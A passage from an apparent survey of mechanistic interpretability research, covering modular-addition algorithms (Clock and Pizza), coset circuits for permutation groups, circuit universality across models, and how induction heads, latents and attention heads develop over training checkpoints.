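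$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On a clock, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, at 0.26 of the distance from the centre to the rim. The hours 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, close to the rim. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30°, or one o'clock. ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The resulting score is

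$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the clock, so a single circle cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

Two measurements follow from the two formulas. *Gradient symmetry* uses cosine similarity to compare how the score responds to small changes in $\mathbf{E}_a$ and in $\mathbf{E}_b$. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so it responds to both in the same way and should score 1. *Distance irrelevance* is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' scores among input pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by the standard deviation of those scores overall. In the Pizza, the score of a correct answer depends only on $a-b$, so this ratio should be near zero. Zhong and colleagues applied both measurements to two networks with $p=59$, and also tested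 how well each network did with only three of its circles.

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula only 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention between these extremes. Networks with a larger share of learned attention tended to use the Clock rather than the Pizza, and wider networks needed a larger share to do so. Some networks may combine both algorithms on different circles. These results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6 to 12% of the deeper ones. The cutoff for "circular" was strict, but many of the excluded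 networks may use neither algorithm.

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that networks do not learn the Clock in practice. They start from the finding that the input to most first-layer neurons, before the ReLU, is close to

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi').$$

If $\phi=\phi'$, this equals

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb)-\sin\phi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb).$$

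The two brackets are the coordinates of $\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b$, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. All neurons with the same frequency then depend on only these two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and one of their Pizza networks. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in a group of neurons with the same frequency.

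They also trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which sum each neuron responded to most. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the distributions for networks with constant and learned attention differed by only 0.034. Both types differed by at least 0.17 from networks that receive the two embeddings side by side and don't have to add them.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer have nearly the same geometry in their first MLP layer, but weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm. The same statistical comparison applied to gradient symmetry gave a difference of 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rate as very strong in their own table. They also found that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks carry a term in $a+b$, as the Clock would require. Those networks probably do mostly what the Pizza does, with some multiplication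 added.

### Matrices or cosets

The next dispute concerns permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of items. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five people in five seats. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single permutation equivalent to doing $b$ and then $a$. This task and modular addition are both examples of *group composition*.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. Mathematicians can stand in for each element of a group with a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. (They call such a set of matrices a representation, which has nothing to do with a network's activations.) The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them and gives each answer $c$ the score

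$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the Clock is a special case.

In a network trained on permutations of five items, the embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions. Sixteen matched the entries of a set of 4×4 matrices, and the other recorded whether the permutation was made of an even or odd number of swaps. Removing the part of the activity that matched the product of the 4×4 matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

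Chughtai and colleagues extended this to seven groups, with four seeds each for MLPs and transformers. They concluded that all the networks used the algorithm but that the seed affected which sets of matrices a network learned, how many, and in what order. They call this evidence for *weak universality*, meaning that networks share common principles, and against *strong universality*, meaning that they learn the same features and circuits every time.

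Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of even and odd. Their explanation uses *cosets*. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move whoever is in seat 5 to seat 1. To check whether the combined permutation does this, a neuron can add two numbers:

| Seat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
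|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| if $b$ moves the person in seat 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| if $a$ moves the person here to seat 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If $b$ moves that person to seat 2 and $a$ moves the person in seat 2 to seat 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. The total is zero only if the two seats are the same. A ReLU also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Checks like this for all 25 pairs of seats identify the permutation.

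Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six. In the vast majority of neurons, the inputs from $a$ and from $b$ were almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. Interventions on the five-item networks supported the coset explanation. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron replace two, reduced the loss, an improvement that the matrix multiplication explanation does not predict.

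Circuits based on cosets would also produce most of what Chughtai and colleagues observed, because a function that is constant on cosets tends to fall within the dimensions belonging to a few sets of matrices. Stander and colleagues therefore have the better-supported account of these networks. Their account also changes which networks count as alike. Circuits for the same kind of coset can match different sets of matrices in different runs. These would be different circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm, but Stander and colleagues found that they behave identically.

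### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to cover all these cases with one description. Their description is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 can be recovered from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

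Numbers that leave the same remainder also form a coset, and a neuron can detect one. When $p=66$, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. When $p=67$, which is prime, there are no such sets, but a neuron with frequency 11 still responds fully to 0, almost fully to 6 and 12, and at 0.96 of full strength to 18. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. In their abstract algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to approximate cosets, and the correct answer is the number that is in one of these cosets for every frequency.

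The description can be tested by counting the frequencies a network uses. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log p$ is enough to separate correct answers from wrong ones. In Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs, the number grew roughly in proportion to $\log p$ over a wide range of $p$. However, one-layer networks without a trainable embedding use about $p/2$ frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

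The claim that every first-layer neuron detects approximate cosets is less informative because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof, any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies the definition. Clock and Pizza networks both use sine waves, so they were almost certain to pass this part of the test. McCracken and colleagues also base the link to permutations on groups at two extremes, without testing any in between.

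A Clock network and a Pizza network run different algorithms if "algorithm" includes how they combine two embeddings, but the same algorithm if it means only using several frequencies to narrow down the answer. Both definitions are valid, but a claim of universality has to specify its level of description. It also has to be tested on a network that could fail, because researchers can make almost any two networks look alike by describing them more loosely.

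### Comparing circuits in language models

Researchers can compare the structure of circuits in separately trained language models, even though the models' heads and neurons don't match up by number. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52 to 82% similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. The paper describes this as partial overlap and says much broader evidence is needed before calling such circuits universal. It would help to compare this range with the similarity between circuits for the same task in one model trained from two random seeds, and between circuits for unrelated tasks.

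Models with a shared checkpoint are easier to compare, since their components correspond one to one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes two such pairs, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. The six tasks range from addition and Boolean logic to science questions. For each task, the study finds a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of 1,000 prompts, paired with slightly altered prompts that have different answers. The circuit for the whole task is then

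$$S_P=\{\text{components that appear in at least a share } P \text{ of the } C_i\}.$$

The threshold $P$ can determine whether two models appear to share a component. Suppose a head appears in 90% of a base model's circuits for a task and 60% of its chat version's. At $P=0.5$ the head belongs to both models' task circuits, but at $P=0.8$ it belongs only to the base model's. Some overlap is also due to chance. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components at this level of detail, so two random circuits of 60 components each would share about 15. And if the same heads appear in the circuits for every task, finding them in both models reveals little about how either model performs addition.

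Even within a single model, whether two circuits look the same can depend on how they are described. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for matching prompts in different languages. Gemma 2 2B used similar components in each language. But when the descriptions also included the directions in which signals pass between components, the circuits clustered by language. On average, they also differed more between languages that are less closely related or have less similar syntax, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only six pairs of languages.

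Sharing also comes in degrees, and some aspects of it may be more universal than others. *What, Where, and How* (2026) applied one fixed method to four combinations of model and language, using models trained on code. The ranking by degree of sharing was the same in different models, but the amount of sharing was not. In a hypothetical case, two languages might share 80% of one structure and 50% of another in one model, but 40% and 20% in a second. Whether the models appear to agree therefore depends on whether a study compares the rankings or the amounts.

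## Following structures through training

Most of the components and circuits described so far come from fully trained networks. Researchers can also watch such parts form, because the developers of some open models publish *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters from different points in training. Each Pythia language model has 154 checkpoints. Eleven are from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to step 512, and the rest are from every 1,000th step up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the full training run uses about 300 billion.

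The simplest way to follow a part through training is to calculate a score for it at every checkpoint, such as the prefix-matching score for induction heads. This works only for parts that researchers already know how to test for. A crosscoder trained on several checkpoints can find latents that nobody was looking for. Other methods measure how the model's predictions change or how its loss responds to small changes in its weights, so they don't need a prior list of parts either.

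### What makes it the same component

An attention head has a fixed place in the network, but its function can change completely during training. Head 6 in layer 4 (L4H6) at step 100,000 developed from L4H6 at step 10,000 through many small changes to its weights. Suppose L4H6 copies names at step 10,000 and a different head copies them at step 100,000. L4H6 is the same head with a new function if heads are identified by place, but the name-copying head has moved if they are identified by function. Researchers can use either criterion, but they need to state which, because a type of head can be stable while the individual heads are not.

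Latents have no such fixed place, and separately trained SAEs often learn different ones. The forum post *sparse features through time* describes training separate SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia 70M and then matching their latents, with some success. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) treats such matching as error-prone and instead fits a single crosscoder to all checkpoints. A latent is then identified across checkpoints mainly by the set of inputs that activate it, and its direction can change.

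### The sudden formation of induction heads

The best-known event in the training of language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, in-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, improved from below 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, on geometric average.

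They also used a method that doesn't require a list of the model's parts. For each checkpoint, they recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and found the two directions in which these lists of losses varied most. Plotted along these two directions, each model traces a path as it trains. The path turned sharply while the induction heads were forming, except in the one-layer model, which cannot form them.

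The models' predictions changed as induction heads would change them. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing later occurrences of "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

In a further experiment, Olsson and colleagues made induction easier. An attention head compares the current token with a vector at each earlier position $j$, called the key $k_j$. In the modified models, each head could learn to mix in the key from the position before:

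$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}, \qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

The key at "Okafor" can then contain information about "Nadia" without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. This makes coincidence unlikely, but the change would also have helped any other mechanism that depends on the previous token. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so the match in timing is weaker evidence there. They acknowledge that a more general ability, such as combining the outputs of several layers, might have produced both the induction heads and the improvement.

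The earlier step in the circuit seems to form at a fairly regular point in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that in Pythia 14M, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed.

### Heads that change function

Induction heads sometimes keep their function for the rest of training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) followed several in a 14-million-parameter model and changed parts of the training data to strengthen or weaken them. The size of the effect varied, but the induction heads kept copying and the other heads stayed distinct from them.

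In larger models, some induction heads appear to become something else. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with *function-vector heads*, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt sets. For example, the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, up:" asks for opposites. To score a head for task $t$, Yin and Steinhardt averaged its output over many prompts for that task, giving a vector $\bar a_t$. They then shuffled the example answers in a prompt, so that it no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. With $p$ for the probability of the correct answer, the score is

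$$S = p(\text{shuffled prompt, head output}=\bar a_t)-p(\text{shuffled prompt}).$$

Yin and Steinhardt calculated induction and function-vector scores at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had earlier scored about as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction, although a short-lived change could have occurred between checkpoints.

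They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, which eventually replaces it. They also consider that these heads may still do both. The induction score measures where a head attends, so it would fall if the head started attending to other things as well, even if it could still perform induction.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because of their ablations. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks specified by examples, even when they left every head in the top 2% for induction intact. But function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so a cutoff at the top 2% doesn't exclude heads that do some of both jobs. A better test would measure what the supposedly converted heads copy when given the repeated random sequences.

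These ablations also gave different results for two measures of in-context learning. In models with over 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt accuracy on the example-based tasks no more than removing random heads did. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads on the difference in loss that Olsson and colleagues used. The formation of induction heads may therefore explain the early improvement in the loss measure better than it explains final accuracy on the tasks.

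### The same algorithm in different heads

If heads can change function, a circuit described at one checkpoint might no longer be accurate at the next. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at each checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the one in which a model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

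Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, L5H9 lost its role as the main successor head, which maps an item in a series to the next one, just as L11H0 took on more of that role. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed through these changes in roles.

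To find out whether the algorithm changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained Pythia 160M chooses the name. It does this in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. (Larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads.)
2. *S-inhibition heads* use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary", while *copy suppression heads* lower the score of the repeated name.

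They then measured how much each step depended on the one before it. Suppose that removing the input from every earlier head to the name movers lowers the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by 4 points, and that removing only the input from S-inhibition heads lowers it by 3. The S-inhibition heads then account for 75% of the effect. These percentages were generally above 50% and stayed fairly stable over training, even when individual heads changed roles. They were also high in larger Pythia models.

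This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out. However, Tigges and colleagues tested only checkpoints at which all the types of head were present, so they could not tell whether a different algorithm came first. They also took the steps of the algorithm from the final checkpoint, so a method that the model used earlier and then abandoned would not show up. They studied only one family of models on easy tasks, and they think that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may give different results.

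The list of components in a circuit was less stable than the algorithm. Tigges and colleagues compared two circuits' lists by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 would score 15/25, or 0.6. The lists changed less in larger models, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed considerably even late in training.

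### Features that appear, persist and fade

To follow latents through training, two 2025 studies trained crosscoders on checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* used activations from a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B at 32 checkpoints, with dictionaries of 98,304 and 32,768 latents respectively. As in comparisons of base and chat models, the length of a latent's direction at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the model uses that latent at that checkpoint.

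Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These are probably like the latents that Heap and colleagues found in networks with random weights. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards. Some of these formed gradually and others abruptly.

Most of these later latents were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. The checkpoints are concentrated near the start of training, so a latent that forms at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present in only 21 of the 32, or 66%. A typical latent in this group therefore lasts for nearly all of the training that remains after it forms.

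The directions were less constant. Around step 1,000, most turned so far that their earlier and later directions were nearly perpendicular, then turned more slowly. Matching by direction, with the usual cutoff of 0.7, would count such a latent as two. The crosscoder counts it as one because it is active on the same inputs. But many of these latents were still very weak before step 1,000, so their early directions may not mean much.

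A crosscoder might also make features seem more persistent than they are, since it favours shared latents. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* argues that merging unrelated features would increase the reconstruction error and produce latents that are hard to interpret, which its evaluation did not find. This argument is reasonable for unrelated features but weaker for related ones, such as a feature for weddings that develops out of a broader feature for family life.

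Complex features tended to appear later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5, and the correlation between these ratings and when the latents peaked was 0.31. The correlation is statistically significant, but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing. In Pythia 6.9B, previous-token latents appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction latents mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

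The second figure is surprising, because induction *heads* appear at around step 1,000. The gap may arise because a head can copy any token as soon as it forms, while latents for particular repeated patterns accumulate later. Either way, when "induction" appears depends on whether a study follows heads or latents.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used fewer checkpoints than the other study but more kinds of model. They chose checkpoints at which either accuracy on subject–verb agreement or the activations in the middle layer had changed markedly.

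| Model | Checkpoints, in training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM 1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Each crosscoder covered two or three checkpoints of one model and had 16,384 latents. Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know when a latent matters to a task, which the length of its direction doesn't reveal. They estimated its effect $E_c$ at each checkpoint $c$, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would fall without it. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

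$$R_c=\frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_{c'}|}.$$

Effects of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula ignores signs, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same share at both. A few latents from Pythia 1B show the range of results.

| Active on | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
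| the word part "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early latents mostly respond to particular word parts, while later ones respond to grammatical categories. The shift continued after accuracy levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, so a model can change how it performs a task without getting better at it. The latent for "man" seems to vanish and return. It may have been present all along without affecting the choice of verb at 4 billion tokens, or the crosscoder may have merged two features that are active on the same words.

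Early in training, many latents in the multilingual model BLOOM respond to only one language. Later latents more often respond to a grammatical pattern in several languages. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important latents for number agreement than before, though their overlap had dipped slightly at 55 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the checkpoints they chose and that labelling the latents was partly subjective.

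Later work also finds that features change fastest near the start of training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that in Pythia 160M and 410M, features emerged, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. It identifies about 50 stable features around which the rest of the representation is organised. These were largely settled by the end of that first 1%, at roughly step 1,400, shortly after the turning point at step 1,000.

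### The local learning coefficient

A head's development can also be measured without specifying what the head does. The *local learning coefficient* describes how the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the current loss. The coefficient is

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0^+}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

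If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the best value of $w$ is 0. The loss is at most $t$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt t$ and $\sqrt t$, so $V(t)=2\sqrt t$. Halving $t$ divides this volume by $\sqrt2$, which gives $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near zero and gives $\lambda=\tfrac14$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. The coefficient therefore measures complexity in the sense that it is low when many changes to the weights make little difference, and high when the weights have to be set precisely.

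*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two refinements. The *weight-refined* coefficient varies only the weights of one component, such as a head. The *data-refined* coefficient measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

They applied these to a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. They had sorted the heads by other means into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and *multigram heads*, which help predict common sequences of several tokens. When they plotted each head's weight-refined coefficient over training, heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves. A standard clustering algorithm given only the curves grouped the heads the same way. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended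 to have memorised more sequences.

The match between curves and types is striking because the coefficient contains no information about what a head attends to. But the match is based on only 16 heads, and "multigram" was the category for every head that fit no other. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently using only the values at the end of training.

The two induction heads, L1H6 and L1H7, had nearly the same coefficient at the end of training, but L1H6 had a clearly higher data-refined coefficient on code. This suggested that L1H6 specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues tested this by ablating each head, and the predictions that worsened most without L1H6 did involve more punctuation and special characters.

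They also found a head, L0H7, that seems to change function. At step 8,500, it helped predict one set of common sequences. By the end of training, at step 50,000, it mattered for closing brackets, apparently by passing information to L1H5 in the second layer. Removing the first-layer multigram heads' input to L1H5 made predictions worse for nested brackets, but had little effect on simple ones by the end of training.

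The coefficient is hard to measure. Researchers estimate it by taking noisy steps around the current weights and averaging the rise in loss. The theory behind this estimate assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

### Susceptibilities and the "rainbow serpent"

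A *susceptibility* measures how a component is involved in predicting one particular token. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$, it is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big],$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in the model's overall loss when only $C$'s weights change, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token $y$, and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance is taken over small random changes to the weights.

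As a simplified example, suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2 units. If they raise $\ell_{xy}-L$ by 0, 2 and 4, the covariance is 1.33 and the susceptibility is −1.33. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than on most others, so the head probably helps predict it. If $\ell_{xy}-L$ instead changes by 0, −1 and −2, the susceptibility is 0.67, and the head probably hinders prediction of that token.

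*Embryology of a Language Model* applied this to the same two-layer transformer. It represented each of 260,000 tokens in context by 16 susceptibilities, one per head. It then plotted the tokens using UMAP, which arranges points in two or three dimensions so that similar ones stay close together, and coloured each point by the kind of token. It did this at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

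The result is a long, thin shape with coloured stripes, which the study calls a "rainbow serpent". A token's position along its length mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole support or suppress that token. The stripes became clear between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when tokens that complete a repeated pattern moved to one side and the body grew thicker. The induction circuit was forming at about this time.

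In another, unexpected change, a group of spaces and line breaks separated from the body early in training and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin". The tokens in the fin follow other spacing characters, and those further out follow longer runs. This suggests that the model learns to count spaces, but the study does not yet explain how.

The anatomical names describe regions of the plot, whose points are tokens, not parts of the network. "Back" and "belly" label the two ends of a statistical direction and are not evidence that a network develops like an embryo. The plot also makes small differences look large. At the end of training, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in susceptibilities, and the fin is not visible in the first three directions, which together account for 98%. The fin persisted under different UMAP settings, and susceptibilities change with the number of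 preceding spaces, so the fin is unlikely to be an artefact of the plot.

The study used four seeds in all, the main one and three others. The same functions ended up in different heads.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (main) | L0H1, L0H4 | L1H6, L1H7 |
| 2 | L0H1 | L1H0 |
| 3 | L0H4 | L1H6 |
| 4 | L0H0, L0H3 | L1H1, L1H3 |

Despite this, all four plots have similar stripes and a spacing fin. As it formed, the fin separated from the body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. All four models had the same architecture, training data and tokeniser. The tokeniser produces many separate spaces, so models with a different tokeniser might not develop a fin.

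## What could organise the catalogues

A list of components records what each one responds to or does. A classification should also give each item one place, group properties that go together, and predict items that nobody has seen yet.

Carl Linnaeus grouped flowering plants mainly by their stamens. Any botanist could classify a plant by counting them, but plants with the same number of stamens often had little else in common. Darwin's theory of common descent gave biologists a reason to group species by ancestry. Close relatives share many traits, so a biologist who knows a few of an animal's traits can guess others. Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict the properties of missing elements. In 1871 he predicted one below aluminium with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Gallium, discovered in 1875, has values of 69.7 and 5.9.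 Mendeleev did not know why his table worked, since nobody had yet discovered protons or electrons.

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because a common cause keeps them together, which is why membership in the kind supports predictions. No single property is required, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Induction heads fit this account fairly well. They combine prefix matching with copying, and training favours the combination because neither is much use alone. Even-numbered neurons don't fit it, because nothing causes them to share any other properties.

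### Families of features

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 differ mainly in orientation, so one variable gives each of them a place. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe many such families. A function $f$ is *equivariant* if transforming its input has a matching effect on its output:

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x).$$

Here $g$ might be a rotation. If ten curve detectors were spaced exactly 36° apart, rotating an image by 36° would shift each neuron's activation to the next neuron in the family.

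Other families vary in scale or hue, and some vary in two ways at once. A colour contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Turning it by 180° swaps the two hues, and so does moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel. A table with eight orientations and eight hues would therefore have 64 cells but only 32 different detectors.

The weights follow the same pattern. If $T$ is a rotation that turns neurons $a$ and $b$ into other members of their families, then approximately

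$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

Anyone who understands one member's circuit can therefore predict the others'. A family also has recognisable gaps, some of which are filled by the extra curve latents that Gorton found. This is the closest parallel here to the discovery of gallium, although the gaps may be only partial, since *Curve Detectors* describes the ten neurons as together covering all orientations.

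Olah and colleagues also tested their families in a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to be unaffected by rotation. The rotated sets included detectors for curves, object boundaries, oriented fur and sharp protruding curves, all of which form families in InceptionV1. The design guarantees the rotated copies but does not determine which features they detect, so the match with InceptionV1 is some evidence for the families. This evidence is informal because the comparison relied on recognising similar features. The network also classified photographs very badly.

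Families become less informative deeper in the network. The middle layers have mirror-image pairs instead of rotated copies, such as detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and looser pairs, such as detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted dogs. Researchers can't predict a third member from a pair unless they know what varies between the two. Olah expects language models to have families too, and cites neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language, which could be arranged in a table of tokens by languages. But it is hard to say which variable would place the latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations in a family.

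### Location and wiring

Researchers might also classify parts by their location and connections. The designers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two processors. One branch developed black-and-white edge filters and the other colour detectors. According to *Branch Specialization*, the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other architectures, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

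The proposed cause is a feedback loop in which early features in a branch make related later features easier to build, and those later features make the early ones more useful. If this is right, branches meet Boyd's condition, because restricted communication keeps related features together.

The grouping also seems to exist in networks without branches. Voss and colleagues looked for the main patterns of connection between neurons in the first two layers of ordinary networks, ignoring the signs of the weights. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide by fineness of detail. A small network with four branches roughly did: one branch handled fine black-and-white detail, one medium and mostly black-and-white, one medium and coloured, and one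 coarse and coloured.

Later layers are harder to classify this way. In AlexNet they contain dozens of small clusters, which are hard to distinguish from noise. When Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of InceptionV1's layer mixed3b together, even the latent most concentrated in the curve-detecting branch was only about 80% there, and many latents seemed to be spread across branches. In a preliminary test on a much later layer, mixed5b, only a small fraction of latents were strongly concentrated in that layer's corresponding branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples of specialisation in the layers between, though these don't show how common it is there.

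Even in small networks, neurons don't always divide neatly by task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on two groups of logic tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one task recoverable with a little retraining. Often they could still recover some of the other task. The tasks were much more entangled with some random seeds than with others, so a map of one network's tasks may not apply to another network trained with a different seed.

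### Directions and hierarchies

SAE latents may be spread over many neurons, but each has a direction, so researchers can group them by angle. The example of pets from earlier shows a difficulty. In the dictionary with two latents, the directions are $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt2$ for dogs and $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt2$ for cats. Their cosine similarity is

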